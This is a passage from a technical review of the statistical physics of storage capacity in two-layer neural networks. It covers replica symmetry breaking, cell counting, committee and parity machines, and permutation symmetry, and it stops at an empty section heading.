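For trees, the one-step form is probably not exact. Monasson and Zecchina conjecture that the breaking becomes continuous as the load increases. Repeating the count of repairs with Malzahn and Engel's one-step results also suggests that one step is not enough. The ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.1 for the committee and from 5.2 to about 1.2 for the parity machine, but it stays above 1 in both cases. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (2024) also treats earlier symmetric and one-step capacities of the tree committee as approximations to the full result. Urbanczik expects extra steps to matter at a finite load but doubts that they change how the capacity grows with $K$.

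### Trees with three hidden units

With three hidden units ($K=3$), the one-step form lowers the committee's calculated capacity from 4.02 to about 3 (Malzahn and Engel obtain 3.14) and the parity machine's from 10.37 to about 5. Replica symmetry breaks well before that, at a load of about 1.8 in the committee and 3.2 in the parity machine, roughly 60% of capacity in each case. Barkai and colleagues compared the committee calculation with simulations at $K=3$, which confirmed that the breaking starts far below capacity. They also analyzed the fully connected committee, where exchanging hidden units splits the solutions in a further way.

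Restricting the weights to +1 and −1 removes the effect. For a tree committee with three hidden units and such weights, the symmetric theory predicts a capacity of 0.92. Barkai and colleagues searched all the weight settings of small networks and found excellent agreement with this prediction. They concluded that replica symmetry holds among the solutions up to capacity.

The two machines with continuous weights break the symmetry in different ways. The one-step formula reduces to the symmetric one if $q_1=q_0$, and also if $m=1$, where $q_1$ drops out because no pairs share a region. In the committee, the symmetric solution becomes unstable at a load that stays finite even for large $K$. In the parity machine, the symmetric solution remains stable against small changes, and the breaking starts from $m=1$. At the onset, the one-step formula gives a $q_1$ of roughly 0.9 while $q_0$ stays at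 0, so solutions in the same region are very similar as soon as regions matter.

In the parity machine, reversing the weights of two hidden units turns a solution into a different but equivalent one, so an overlap of $q_1$ in one hidden unit is as likely to appear as $-q_1$. The one-step calculation leaves out these mirror copies. Its $1-m$ is therefore the probability that two solutions share a region after we undo any reversals, and the true number of regions is four times the number it counts.

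Monasson and Zecchina worked out that, above the onset, the solutions form a finite number of large regions, each containing exponentially many cells. Two solutions have overlap $q_0$ if they are in different regions, a higher overlap $q_1$ if they are in different cells of the same region, and a still higher overlap if they are in the same cell. They checked this structure numerically only for the parity machine, where $q_0=0$ simplifies the calculation.

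A region therefore differs from a connected component. In the parity machine, each cell is its own component, so a region is a cluster of separate cells that lie close together. In the committee machine, some of the cells in a region may join.

### Many pieces, one overlap

Below a load of 3.2, the parity machine's solution space is split into disconnected domains, yet replica symmetry is exact. Physicists call this disconnection ergodicity breaking, because a random walk that starts in one domain can never reach the others. In *Domains of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in multilayer neural networks*, Monasson and O'Kane (1994) used a toy model to show that ergodicity breaking and replica symmetry breaking are not equivalent. They calculated the distribution of domain sizes and compared it with the replica calculation of the Gardner volume.

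If a solution space consists of five equal pieces, two random solutions fall in the same piece 20% of the time. With a thousand equal pieces, they do so 0.1% of the time. In a multilayer network, the number of cells grows exponentially with $N$, so the chance that two solutions share one shrinks exponentially. A tree parity machine with 300 inputs and 150 patterns has about $10^{90}$ cells. If they were all the same size, two random solutions would share a cell about once in $10^{90}$ draws.

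Practically every pair of solutions therefore comes from two different cells. In a large network, almost all such pairs have the same overlap, which is 0 for the parity machine. Pairs from the same cell have a larger overlap, but their share of the distribution vanishes as the network grows, leaving a single peak, as the symmetric form requires. Monasson and Zecchina remark that the standard volume calculation is then correct but does not reveal the geometry. To see the cells, one has to select pairs with the same internal representation.

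One-step replica symmetry breaking thus requires a non-vanishing share of pairs of solutions to lie unusually close together. This happens when a few regions dominate, but not when the solutions are scattered across an enormous number of small regions, even if no path connects any two of those regions. The parity machine can therefore violate the rule of thumb that Malzahn and Engel cite.

### Two overlaps, perhaps one piece

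Replica symmetry breaking also does not prove that the solution space is disconnected. An overlap distribution shows only where the volume lies, and a connection between two regions can have almost no volume. The overlap distribution therefore does not establish Barkai and colleagues' claim that the committee machine's solution space breaks into many disjoint subregions beyond the onset of symmetry breaking.

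Two balls of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, joined by a tube of length 1 and radius 1/2, form a connected set, but the tube holds only about $10^{-30}$ of the total volume. Random points almost never fall in the tube, so the distribution of distances between pairs of them would look the same without it. In a network with thousands of weights, the replica calculation would not detect even a fairly wide passage between regions of solutions.

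This also applies when the distribution has an overlap gap, a range of overlaps that no two typical solutions have. A path between regions would have to cross that range by passing through atypical solutions. Only the stronger overlap gap property, under which no two solutions, typical or not, have such overlaps, would rule out the path. For the tree committee above a load of 1.8, the one-step calculation does not establish that property. If the breaking is continuous, there may be no gap even among typical solutions.

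The same caution applies to the AND machine. Even if its replica symmetry does break near capacity, its solution space may still be connected.

The table compares connectedness and replica symmetry for networks with continuous weights below capacity. The multilayer networks have a tree architecture and three hidden units.

| Case | Solution space | Overlap of two random solutions | Replica symmetry |
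|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | One convex piece | One value | Exact |
| AND machine | Almost certainly one component below a load of 0.67; unsettled above | One value at low load | Disputed near capacity; the count of repairs suggests it breaks |
| Parity machine, load below 3.2 | Exponentially many separate cells | One value, 0 | Exact |
| Parity machine, load above 3.2 | Exponentially many separate cells, clustered into a few large regions | 0 or $\pm q_1$ in the one-step form | Broken |
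| Committee, load above 1.8 | A few large regions with exponentially many cells each; thin connections possible | $q_0$ or $q_1$ in the one-step form, perhaps a continuum | Broken |

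## Counting the internal representations

The Gardner volume is a sum over all cells, so it does not determine how many cells there are or how large each one is. Monasson and Zecchina recover both by weighting the cells according to size, a method Monasson and O'Kane had tried on their toy model the year before.

### Weighting cells by their size

Suppose a solution space consists of one large cell, a hundred medium ones and ten thousand tiny ones. Raise the volume of every cell to some power $r$ and add up the results for each kind:

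| Cells | Volume of each | Total at $r=0$ | Total at $r=1$ | Total at $r=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ | 1 | 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $10^{-3}$ | 100 | 0.1 | $10^{-7}$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 10,000 | 0.01 | $10^{-14}$ |

At $r=0$ every cell counts as 1, so the sum is the number of cells, and the tiny cells contribute 99% of it. At $r=1$ the sum is the volume of the solution space, and the medium cells contribute 83%. At $r=3$ the single large cell contributes 91%. Raising $r$ therefore makes the sum depend less on the most numerous cells and more on the largest.

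In a tree network with $N$ inputs, both the sizes and the numbers of cells are exponential in $N$. Let there be $e^{N\mathcal N(w)}$ cells of volume $e^{-Nw}$, so that a larger $w$ means a smaller cell. Monasson and Zecchina compute the function

$$g(r)=-\frac{1}{Nr}\Big\langle\ln\sum_T V_T^{\,r}\Big\rangle .$$

When $N$ is large, cells of one size dominate the sum, as in the columns of the table but far more sharply. That size is the one for which $\mathcal N(w)-rw$ is greatest, so

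$$-r\,g(r)=\max_w\big[\mathcal N(w)-r\,w\big].$$

This is a Legendre transform, and one can undo it by differentiating:

$$w(r)=\frac{d\,(r g)}{dr},\qquad \mathcal N(w(r))=r^2\,\frac{dg}{dr}.$$

Knowing $g$ for every $r$ thus gives the number of cells of each size, without a search for any individual cell.

The most important values of $r$ are 1 and 0. At $r=1$, the formula picks out the cells that make up nearly all of the Gardner volume, where typical solutions lie. The logarithm of the number of these cells, divided by $N$, is $\mathcal N_D$. At $r=0$, every occupied cell counts equally, and the logarithm of the total number of occupied cells, divided by $N$, is $\mathcal N_R$, which is at least as large as $\mathcal N_D$.

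Both numbers also measure information. Suppose someone draws a random solution and reveals its table of hidden signs, but not its weights. The average information in the table is

$$I=-\sum_T\frac{V_T}{V}\ln\frac{V_T}{V},$$

and Monasson and Zecchina show that this equals $\mathcal N_D$ per input. If all the occupied cells had the same volume, the table would be as informative as possible, and $I$ would equal $\mathcal N_R$ per input. In the example above, the table carries 7.5 bits out of a possible 13.3, because a random solution almost always avoids the tiny cells.

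The division into cells also works without a hidden layer. *Theory and learning protocols for the material tempotron model* (2013) applies it to a model neuron that receives its input over time, with moments in time replacing hidden units.

### Two kinds of copies

To compute $g(r)$, Monasson and Zecchina use $n$ groups of $r$ copies of the network. Copies in the same group must have the same table of hidden signs, while different groups may have different tables. The simplest guess is then that two copies have overlap $q_*$ if they share a table and $q$ if they do not. With the notation of the one-step volume formula for trees, their result is

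$$-g(r)=\operatorname*{extr}_{q,\,q_*}\left\{\frac{q}{2D}+\frac{1}{2r}\ln\frac{D}{1-q_*}+\frac12\ln(1-q_*)+\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big\langle\ln\sum_{\tau}\big\langle\Phi_\tau^{\,r}\big\rangle_{z}\Big\rangle_{y}\right\},$$

with $D=1-q_*+r(q_*-q)$. Here $\tau$ runs over the hidden sign patterns that the decoder allows for one training pattern, and $\Phi_\tau$ is the probability of $\tau$, so the $\Phi_\tau$ add up to $\Phi$.

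This is almost the one-step formula, with $r$ in place of $m$, and Urbanczik points out the same resemblance for the fully connected committee. But the one-step calculation adjusts $m$ until the expression is stationary, while the count fixes $r$ in advance. The one-step formula also contains $\big(\sum_\tau\Phi_\tau\big)^m$, whereas the count contains $\sum_\tau\Phi_\tau^{\,r}$ because it treats each cell separately.

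At $r=1$ the second difference disappears and $q_*$ drops out, leaving the ordinary replica-symmetric volume. The cells appear only in the derivative of $g$ at $r=1$.

### The number of cells in a parity machine

For the parity machine with at least three hidden units, the symmetric calculation gives a closed formula for $\mathcal N_R$. The same formula follows from the perceptron counting formula $C(P,N)$, without using replicas.

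Each hidden unit has $N/K$ inputs, so it can produce $C(P,N/K)$ different rows of signs, and $K$ units together can produce $C(P,N/K)^K$ tables. For a given table, the decoder turns each column into an output, which agrees with that pattern's random label half the time. A table therefore fits all $P$ labels with probability $2^{-P}$, and the average number of occupied cells is

$$\frac{C(P,N/K)^K}{2^P}.$$

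Below a load of $2/K$, a hidden unit can produce nearly every row, and the average is close to its maximum of $2^{(K-1)P}$. Above that load, taking the logarithm and dividing by $N$ gives, for large $N$,

$$\mathcal N_R=\alpha K\ln(\alpha K)-(\alpha K-1)\ln(\alpha K-1)-\alpha\ln 2 .$$

With $K=3$ the formula applies from a load of 2/3, where it gives $\tfrac43\ln2\approx0.92$, matching the full count of four tables per pattern. The value then rises to about 1.35 at a load of 1.6, because new patterns split cells faster than their labels eliminate them, and falls to zero at 5.42.

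In the tree with 300 inputs and three hidden units, the average number of cells is about $10^{90}$ with 150 patterns, $10^{171}$ with 480 and $10^{20}$ with 1,500. The solution space keeps shrinking as patterns are added. It has far more cells at 480 patterns than at 150, but each is far smaller. At 480 patterns, some choice of weights produces only about one in $10^{118}$ of the tables that the decoder allows.

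The average number of occupied cells also proves an upper limit on the load, because if the average goes to zero, so does the probability that any cell is occupied. A large tree with three hidden units therefore almost never stores random labels at a load above 5.42. This limit holds for every decoder, since the argument doesn't depend on the choice of decoder. For a single unit, the same calculation gives 2, which is the exact capacity.

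Physicists call this the Mitchison–Durbin bound, after Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin. Their paper *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989) covers networks with $n$ inputs, $h$ hidden units, $s$ outputs and adjustable weights throughout. Such a network can store at most $n\,t\log t$ patterns, where $t=1+h/s$. With one output and many hidden units, that is roughly $\log h$ patterns per weight.

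### Why the average can be far too high

A bound that ignores the decoder can be very loose, as it is for the AND machine with three hidden units. Half of the random labels are +1, and every hidden unit must output + on those patterns. A unit with $N/3$ inputs can do this for at most $2N/3$ patterns, so the load can be at most 4/3. This limit is close to Malzahn and Engel's capacity of 1.31 and far below the 5.42 obtained by ignoring the decoder.

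The cause is the same as for the average volume. Each table the hidden units can produce belongs to exactly one labelling. Three random signs are all positive with probability 1/8, so nearly all of these tables belong to labellings in which about an eighth of the labels are +1. Random labels are almost never that unbalanced, but the average includes the rare cases in which they are.

The committee has a milder bias. Its labels are balanced, but they tend to resemble those of a single perceptron. Urbanczik notes that if the hidden units' weight vectors are orthogonal, as in a tree, a perceptron whose weight vector is their sum agrees with a large committee on about 80% of random inputs. Labellings that a perceptron nearly reproduces therefore get more tables than average, and a typical random labelling gets fewer.

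For parity, knowing one or two of the three hidden signs gives no information about the product of all three. This fits Monasson and Zecchina's result that the symmetric count for the parity machine equals the average count. Even so, they find that the symmetric solution becomes unstable at a load of $3.27/K$, or 1.09 for three hidden units. Beyond that point, the symmetric formula is still an upper limit on the typical number of cells, but it is probably not exact.

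### Capacity for three hidden units

Every solution lies in some cell, so the capacity is the load at which the last occupied cells disappear. Calculations for trees with three hidden units give the following loads.

| | Parity | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry breaks | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Symmetric $\mathcal N_D$ reaches zero | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| One-step capacity | about 5 | 3 to 3.14 |
| Symmetric $\mathcal N_R$ reaches zero | 5.4 | 3.5 |
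| Proven upper bound on the capacity | 5.42 | 3.43 |
| Symmetric capacity | 10.37 | 4.02 |

There is always at least one cell, so $\mathcal N_D$ cannot be negative. The symmetric theory must therefore fail before its $\mathcal N_D$ reaches zero, and it does in both machines. Monasson and Zecchina repeated the calculation for the parity machine with one step of symmetry breaking, which raised the load at which $\mathcal N_D$ vanishes from 3.8 to about 5. The cells that hold the volume then vanish at the same load as the volume itself. The value of 5 is extrapolated, because their numerical results became imprecise above a load of about 4.1.

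The zero of $\mathcal N_R$ is wrong in the other direction. The true values satisfy $\alpha_D\le\alpha_R\le\alpha_c$, where $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_R$ are the loads at which the two counts vanish and $\alpha_c$ is the capacity. But the symmetric $\alpha_R$ lies above the one-step capacity in both machines. Urbanczik explains this by comparing the two formulas. For powers below 1, a sum of powers is at least as large as the power of the sum, so replacing the power of the sum with the sum of powers can only raise the capacity. As the load approaches this raised value, $m$ goes to zero, which is the limit that gives the count of all cells. The symmetric $\alpha_R$ is therefore an upper bound on the one-step capacity, although by definition it should be a lower bound on the true capacity. Urbanczik concludes that replica symmetry also breaks in the count, presumably among networks with different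 tables.

When $K$ is small, even an exact count would give only a lower bound on the capacity. In a perceptron, the single row of the table has to equal the labels, so at most one cell is occupied. The logarithm of the count is therefore zero from the start, even though the cell stays non-empty up to a load of 2. With many hidden units, the gap between the bound and the capacity should close, because each cell then has almost no volume.

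Stojnic (2023), in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*, showed that the committee's replica-symmetric capacity is a rigorous upper bound on its true capacity for every odd number of hidden units. The old value of 4.02 is therefore a valid upper bound, but not the capacity itself. *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2023) lowers the bound to 3.43 for three hidden units, 4.03 for five and 4.39 for seven. The bound of 3.43 is consistent with the one-step values of 3 and 3.14 but rules out the 3.5 from the symmetric count.

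### Capacity for many hidden units

When $K$ is large, the formula for the parity machine simplifies to

$$\mathcal N_R\approx\ln K+\ln\alpha+1-\alpha\ln2 ,$$

which reaches zero at a load that grows as $\ln K/\ln 2$. Barkai, Hansel and Kanter, in *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network*, had already obtained this growth from the volume with a single step of symmetry breaking, in place of the symmetric $K^2$. Since it coincides with the upper bound, they suggested that it is exact. The smaller terms matter for a long time, however. At $K=1000$ the leading term alone gives a load of 10, while the full formula reaches zero at about 15.3.

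The committee was harder. Its symmetric capacity, which for large $K$ approaches $4.79\sqrt K$ according to Stojnic, first exceeds the Mitchison–Durbin bound at seven hidden units, where it is 7.31 and the bound is 7.05. Barkai and colleagues concluded from their one-step calculation that the capacity probably grows logarithmically, but they did not obtain a formula. Monasson and Zecchina did, by counting cells:

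$$\mathcal N_R\approx\mathcal N_D\approx\ln K-\frac{\pi^2\alpha^2}{256},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha_c\approx\frac{16}{\pi}\sqrt{\ln K}.$$

In a parity machine, each further pattern reduces the logarithm of the number of internal representations by the same amount. In a committee machine, each further pattern reduces it by more than the last, so the capacity grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of hidden units. Two random solutions of a large parity machine are unrelated, while those of a committee machine have an overlap of about $1-128/(\pi^2\alpha^2)$, or 0.87 at a load of $\alpha = 10$, so the committee's cells are packed into one part of the weight space.

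For networks of ordinary size, the committee formula is only a guide to the trend. With seven hidden units it gives a capacity of 7.1, above Stojnic's bound of 4.39. Below about 260,000 hidden units, it also gives the committee a higher capacity than the parity machine's $\ln K/\ln2$. Its predictions are still far lower than those of the symmetric theory. At $K=1000$, the committee formula $\frac{16}{\pi}\sqrt{\ln K}$ gives 13.4 patterns per weight, while the symmetric theory's $4.79\sqrt K$ gives about 151.

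Two arguments support the formula in the limit itself, though neither is a proof. Monasson and Zecchina tested whether their symmetric solution is stable, which requires a certain quantity to stay below $1/K^2$. For a large committee, the quantity is roughly $0.046/K$. They call the solution marginally stable because the difference goes to zero as $K$ grows, but this is rather weak support, since the quantity exceeds its bound by a factor that grows with $K$. Urbanczik's argument seems better. The one-step calculation and the count give the same leading growth if only a few hidden sign patterns contribute to the sum over $\tau$, and the scaling of the overlaps in the fully connected committee suggests that this is so. Urbanczik adds that proving this would require quite intricate combinatorics.

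### Checking the count by enumeration

Cocco and colleagues tested the theory by listing every cell of small parity machines with three hidden units and weights of +1 or −1. In one set of experiments they measured the number and size of the cells at different loads, for networks with 15, 21 and 27 inputs. In another they fixed the load at 0.33, added networks with 33 inputs, and measured $g(r)$ for powers between −1.5 and 3. They averaged over up to 10,000 random training sets for the smallest networks and as few as 50 for larger ones.

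There are $2^N$ weight settings, and each of the $P$ patterns eliminates about half of those that remain, which leaves about $2^{N-P}$ solutions. The division of these solutions among cells changes at three loads.

Up to a load of 0.277, every table that the decoder allows has a cell. A single unit with weights of ±1 has a capacity of 0.83 patterns per weight, and 0.277 is a third of that, because each hidden unit sees a third of the inputs. Beyond this load some cells are empty, and the most numerous ones contain so few solutions that their number no longer grows exponentially with $N$. At 0.41 the same happens to the cells that make up most of the solution space. From there on, cells and solutions are equally numerous to leading order, with

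$$\mathcal N_D=\mathcal N_R=(1-\alpha)\ln2 .$$

Both reach zero at a load of 1, which is the capacity.

A network with 33 inputs and 11 patterns has a load of one third, between the first two thresholds. On average, about 4.2 million of its 8.6 billion weight settings are solutions. The theoretical value of $\mathcal N_R$ is 0.43, which corresponds to about 1.5 million cells, or about three solutions per cell.

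The enumeration agreed closely with the predictions, including both thresholds below capacity. At a load of 0.33, for example, the theory predicts that $r\,g(r)$ is constant for $r$ below 0.4, because the smallest possible cells contain a single solution. The measured curves approach this behaviour even though the networks had at most 11 weights per hidden unit.

This tests the method for binary weights, though, and Cocco and colleagues stress that symmetry breaks in a different place when weights are continuous. Physicists say a system freezes when its number of available states stops being exponential. With binary weights, the freezing happens inside each cell, which shrinks to a handful of solutions with an overlap near 1. The cells themselves remain exponentially numerous and unrelated to each other right up to capacity.

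A cell of real-valued weights can't run out of solutions in this way, because it contains infinitely many points however small it becomes. With real-valued weights, the symmetry breaks between cells, which group into a few large regions. The enumeration therefore supports the method of weighting and counting cells, but it did not test this grouping.

### How the hidden units divide the work

Engel worked out what a typical table looks like for solutions near capacity, assuming replica symmetry. All $2^K$ hidden sign patterns start out equally likely, and training moves those that give the wrong output just across the nearest boundary where the output changes.

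In a parity machine, flipping any one hidden sign changes the output, so all the allowed sign patterns end up equally likely. Knowing some of the hidden signs then doesn't help predict the others until only one is missing. In a committee, the corrected patterns end up with the narrowest possible majority. Engel's formula implies that each unit in a committee of 25 agrees with the label on only 55% of the training patterns.

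Replica symmetry fails near capacity, so Malzahn and Engel repeated the calculation with one step of symmetry breaking. Their results for the committee with three hidden units follow.

| At capacity | Replica-symmetric | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns per weight | 4.02 | 3.14 |
| Hidden sums pushed just across zero | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| A given unit agrees with the label | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Two given units agree with each other | 41.7% | 42.8% |
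| All three units agree with the label | 12.5% | 14.2% |

Between the two calculations, the capacity falls by more than a fifth and the share of hidden sums right at the border falls by 42%, but the agreement between hidden units hardly changes. In both calculations, two hidden units agree less than half the time, because the committee machine benefits most when its units make mistakes on different patterns. Engel predicted in 1996 that the agreement would hardly change, arguing that the signs of the hidden sums matter here and their exact sizes do not. For the parity machine, the correlations cannot change at all because the symmetry of the product already fixes them.

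These are averages over the training patterns, so solutions with quite different tables can have the same averages. In two typical committee solutions, each hidden unit may be right on about 71% of the patterns, but which patterns it gets right may differ between the solutions.

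## Copies made by exchanging hidden units

Two solutions of a fully connected network can have different tables of hidden signs just because their hidden units are in a different order. Every hidden unit receives the whole input, and a committee gives all the units' outputs equal weight. Swapping all the weights of two units therefore swaps two rows of the table but doesn't change the network's output for any input. So a solution with $K$ different hidden units has $K!$ versions, which is 6 for three units, about 3.6 million for ten and about $10^{158}$ for a hundred.

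A tree network has no such copies, because each hidden unit receives a different group of inputs. If two units swap weights, each has weights that were fitted to the other's inputs. The network then computes a different function, which will generally get some of the training patterns wrong.

### Comparing unit with unit

To find out whether the copies lie together, one compares every hidden unit of one solution with every hidden unit of another. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use three overlaps. For two solutions $w$ and $w'$ and two different hidden units $k$ and $l$, they are

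$$q=\frac1N\,w_k\cdot w'_k,\qquad d=\frac1N\,w_k\cdot w'_l,\qquad c=\frac1N\,w_k\cdot w_l .$$

So $q$ compares the same unit in two solutions, $d$ compares different units in two solutions, and $c$ compares different units within one solution.

If one region contains a solution and all its reordered copies, a random solution from that region is equally likely to have its units in any order. Unit 1 of one solution then resembles units 1 and 2 of another equally, so $q=d$. If the copies lie in separate regions, units with the same number have matching roles in any two solutions from the same region, so $q$ is larger than $d$. Physicists call this separation permutation symmetry breaking.

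Once the copies separate, they alone produce several overlaps. With three hidden units, two random solutions have their units in the same order one time in six, and the overlap averaged over the units is then $q$. Half the time exactly one unit is in its matching place, and the average is $(q+2d)/3$. A third of the time none is, and the average is $d$. To exclude this effect, physicists work within a single ordering, just as they leave out the mirror copies of the parity machine. Replica symmetry here means that every pair of solutions in the same ordering has the same $q$ and the same $d$.

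Copies can be disconnected even when $q$ and $d$ are equal. In a fully connected parity machine, swapping two hidden units with different rows changes the table, so the copy lies in another cell. Different cells of a parity machine belong to different components. The copy is therefore disconnected from the original at every load, including low loads where $q$ and $d$ are both zero.

### Low and high load

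When the load of a committee machine is below $2/K$, an error-free path leads from every solution to the same end point, whatever the order of the solution's hidden units. The copies are therefore connected to each other.

Barkai and colleagues calculated that permutation symmetry holds in the fully connected committee at low load and breaks at a higher load that is still below capacity. The solution space then separates into regions that differ only in the order of the hidden units, so the regions have equal volumes. To test this for three hidden units, they ran random walks through the solution space and calculated the overlaps. They found good evidence of broken permutation symmetry at loads of about 2. However, a random walk can miss a narrow connection, so this does not rule out a path between the regions.

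According to Xiong, Kwon and Oh, in *The Storage Capacity of a Fully-Connected Committee Machine*, the change is usually abrupt, and afterwards each hidden unit has a specialised role. A similar change, which physicists call specialisation, occurs when a teacher network supplies the labels. It is gradual for some types of hidden unit, as the title of *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) indicates.

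### Division of labour

Barkai and colleagues also found, in both theory and simulation, that the weights from one input to two different hidden units are negatively correlated, so $c$ is below zero. There is a limit to this, because the sum of the $K$ weight vectors cannot have a negative squared length:

$$\frac1N\Big|\sum_k w_k\Big|^2=K+K(K-1)\,c\ \ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\ge-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

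For three units the limit is $-1/2$. At this limit the weight vectors point 120° apart in a plane, and any two units agree on a third of random inputs. For a hundred units the limit is about $-0.01$, which looks negligible. Xiong and colleagues recount that Engel and coworkers had expected fully connected and tree committees to have similar capacities per weight, because the overlap between hidden units goes to zero as $K$ grows.

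A hundred units form 4,950 pairs, and at the limit their weight vectors add up to zero. According to Urbanczik, a large committee with weight vectors at right angles resembles a single perceptron, which limits what it can store, but when the vectors add up to zero, no perceptron predicts the committee's output better than chance.

For large $K$, the predicted capacities in patterns per weight are

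$$\alpha_c^{\text{tree}}\approx\frac{16}{\pi}\sqrt{\ln K},\qquad \alpha_c^{\text{full}}\approx\frac{16}{\pi-2}\sqrt{\ln K}.$$

Monasson and Zecchina obtained the tree value by counting cells. The fully connected value is 2.75 times as large. Xiong and colleagues give it per input, as $\frac{16}{\pi-2}K\sqrt{\ln K}$, where the factor of $K$ appears because each input has $K$ weights. In *Storage capacity of the fully-connected committee machine* (1997), Urbanczik also obtained the capacity from the load at which no cells remain.

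The prefactor is less certain than the growth with $K$. *Storage Capacities of Committee Machines with Overlapping and Nonoverlapping Receptive-Fields* (Kwon and Oh, 1997) calculated the volume with one step of replica symmetry breaking and found values smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ for both architectures. Xiong and colleagues left open which method is better. Urbanczik's unproven argument that the two agree to leading order would favour the larger value. Both methods give the fully connected committee the same advantage, a factor of 2.75.

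These formulas give very little information about networks of realistic size. The average number of occupied cells gives an upper bound that also holds for fully connected networks. The formula with 16 in the numerator exceeds this bound for any committee with fewer than about $10^{35}$ hidden units.

### Gradual and sudden onsets

Nishiyama and Ohzeki repeated the volume calculation for hidden units with smoother outputs than a sign. Their network applies an activation function $g$ to each hidden sum, multiplies the result by a fixed output weight $v_k$ and takes the sign of the total:

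$$\sigma=\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_k v_k\,g(w_k\cdot x)\right).$$

Half of the output weights $v_k$ are $+1$ and half are $-1$. In general, only units with the same output weight can swap, so the network has $\left[(K/2)!\right]^2$ copies of each solution. If $g$ is odd ($g(-x)=-g(x)$), units with opposite output weights can also swap if both reverse the signs of their incoming weights. In the three overlaps, the weights into units with $v_k=-1$ likewise have their signs reversed.

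The calculation takes $N$ to infinity first and then $K$. In this limit, $c$ reaches its lowest possible value, $-1/(K-1)$, at every load. Within each solution the weight vectors, with signs counted as above, therefore add up to zero. It follows that any unit of one solution has a total overlap of zero with all the units of another solution:

$$q+(K-1)\,d=0 .$$

This relation largely determines how the copies separate. In a very wide network, the sum inside the sign is normally distributed over random inputs. Let $\lambda$ be the covariance of this sum between two solutions. For small $q$,

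$$\lambda=\langle g'\rangle^2\big[q+(K-1)d\big]+\tfrac12\langle g''\rangle^2q^2+\tfrac16\langle g'''\rangle^2q^3+\dots,$$

where the brackets denote averages over a standard normal input. The first term comes from the linear part of the activation function, the part of a unit's output that is proportional to its input sum. This term vanishes because the linear parts of all the units cancel. Two slightly similar solutions therefore agree more often than chance only by an amount of order $q^2$.

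The cost of similarity, which comes from the rarity of similar pairs, is of order $q^2$ as well. Putting both effects into the replica-symmetric volume gives

$$\frac{1}{NK}\langle\ln V\rangle\approx-\alpha\ln2+\frac{q^2}{4}-\frac{\alpha\,\langle g''\rangle^2}{2\pi\left(\sigma_g^2-\langle g'\rangle^2\right)}\,q^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of $g$ for a standard normal input. The replica method requires a minimum over $q$, so $q=0$ is stable as long as the cost is larger than the gain:

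$$\alpha<\frac{\pi}{2}\,\frac{\sigma_g^2-\langle g'\rangle^2}{\langle g''\rangle^2}.$$

The limit is $\frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{\pi}{2}-1\right)\approx0.897$ for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and $\pi/4\approx0.785$ for a unit that squares its input sum. In both cases, $q$ then rises gradually from zero and the units take on separate roles.

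An odd activation function has $\langle g''\rangle=0$, so the gain from agreement starts only at order $q^3$. A small overlap is therefore never favorable, at any load, for the same reason as in a parity machine with three hidden units, and the symmetry can break only by a jump. Nishiyama and Ohzeki worked this out for the error function (erf), a smooth S-shaped curve. A second solution of the equations appears at a load of 3.949, with $q\approx0.41$, and becomes the favored one at 4.142, with $q\approx0.59$. The sign function is also odd, which fits the jump that Xiong and colleagues describe.

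The onset can be abrupt even when $\langle g''\rangle$ is nonzero. For $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x)+0.05x^2$, a jump occurs at 3.57, below the stability limit of 7.09.

### Both symmetries at once

Nishiyama and Ohzeki find that replica symmetry breaks at the same load as permutation symmetry. For ReLU and quadratic units, the de Almeida–Thouless stability condition reduces to the formula above when $q$ is small. For erf units, the solution with $q=0$ satisfies the condition up to a load of 4.142, and the solutions with $q>0$ violate it as soon as they appear.

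This evidence is weaker for erf, because the test only covers small changes, and the parity machine passes it even after replica symmetry has broken. Setting $q_0=0$ in Nishiyama and Ohzeki's one-step formula and looking for a breaking that starts from $m=1$, as in the parity machine, gives an onset at a load of about 2.3, with $q_1$ near 0.8. So 4.14 is better read as an upper limit on the onset.

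The table gives the capacities at zero margin, together with the load at which training began to fail in Nishiyama and Ohzeki's experiment.

| | ReLU | erf | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of permutation symmetry breaking | 0.897 | 4.14; about 2.3 from $m=1$ | 0.785 |
| Tree, symmetric capacity | 2.93 | 2.45 | 4 |
| Fully connected, symmetric capacity | 5.50 | 7.22 | 4 |
| Fully connected, one-step capacity | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.38 |
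| Training fails near | 2.5 | 3.8 | – |

Unlike the capacity of sign units, all these values stay finite however wide the network is. The symmetric ones come from

$$\alpha_{\text{RS}}=\frac{2\left(\langle g'^2\rangle-\langle g'\rangle^2\right)}{\sigma_g^2-\langle g'\rangle^2},$$

and leaving out both $\langle g'\rangle^2$ terms gives the value for the tree. These terms describe the division of labour. A quadratic unit has no linear part to cancel, so full connection does not raise its symmetric capacity.

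Nishiyama and Ohzeki interpret the difference between $q$ and $d$ as a splitting of the solution space into disjoint regions. Quadratic units show that this does not follow. Two of them with output weight $+1$ together contribute $(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$ to the sum. This stays the same for every input if one rotates the pair:

$$w_1\to\cos\theta\,w_1+\sin\theta\,w_2,\qquad w_2\to\cos\theta\,w_2-\sin\theta\,w_1 .$$

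At 90° the two units have swapped places, apart from a minus sign that squaring removes. So the two copies are joined, at any load, by a path of networks that all compute the same function. Along the path, the squared lengths of the two weight vectors typically change by a fraction of at most $1/(K-1)$. The calculation excludes this path because it fixes every length exactly, though the path departs from those lengths only slightly.

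### What training reached

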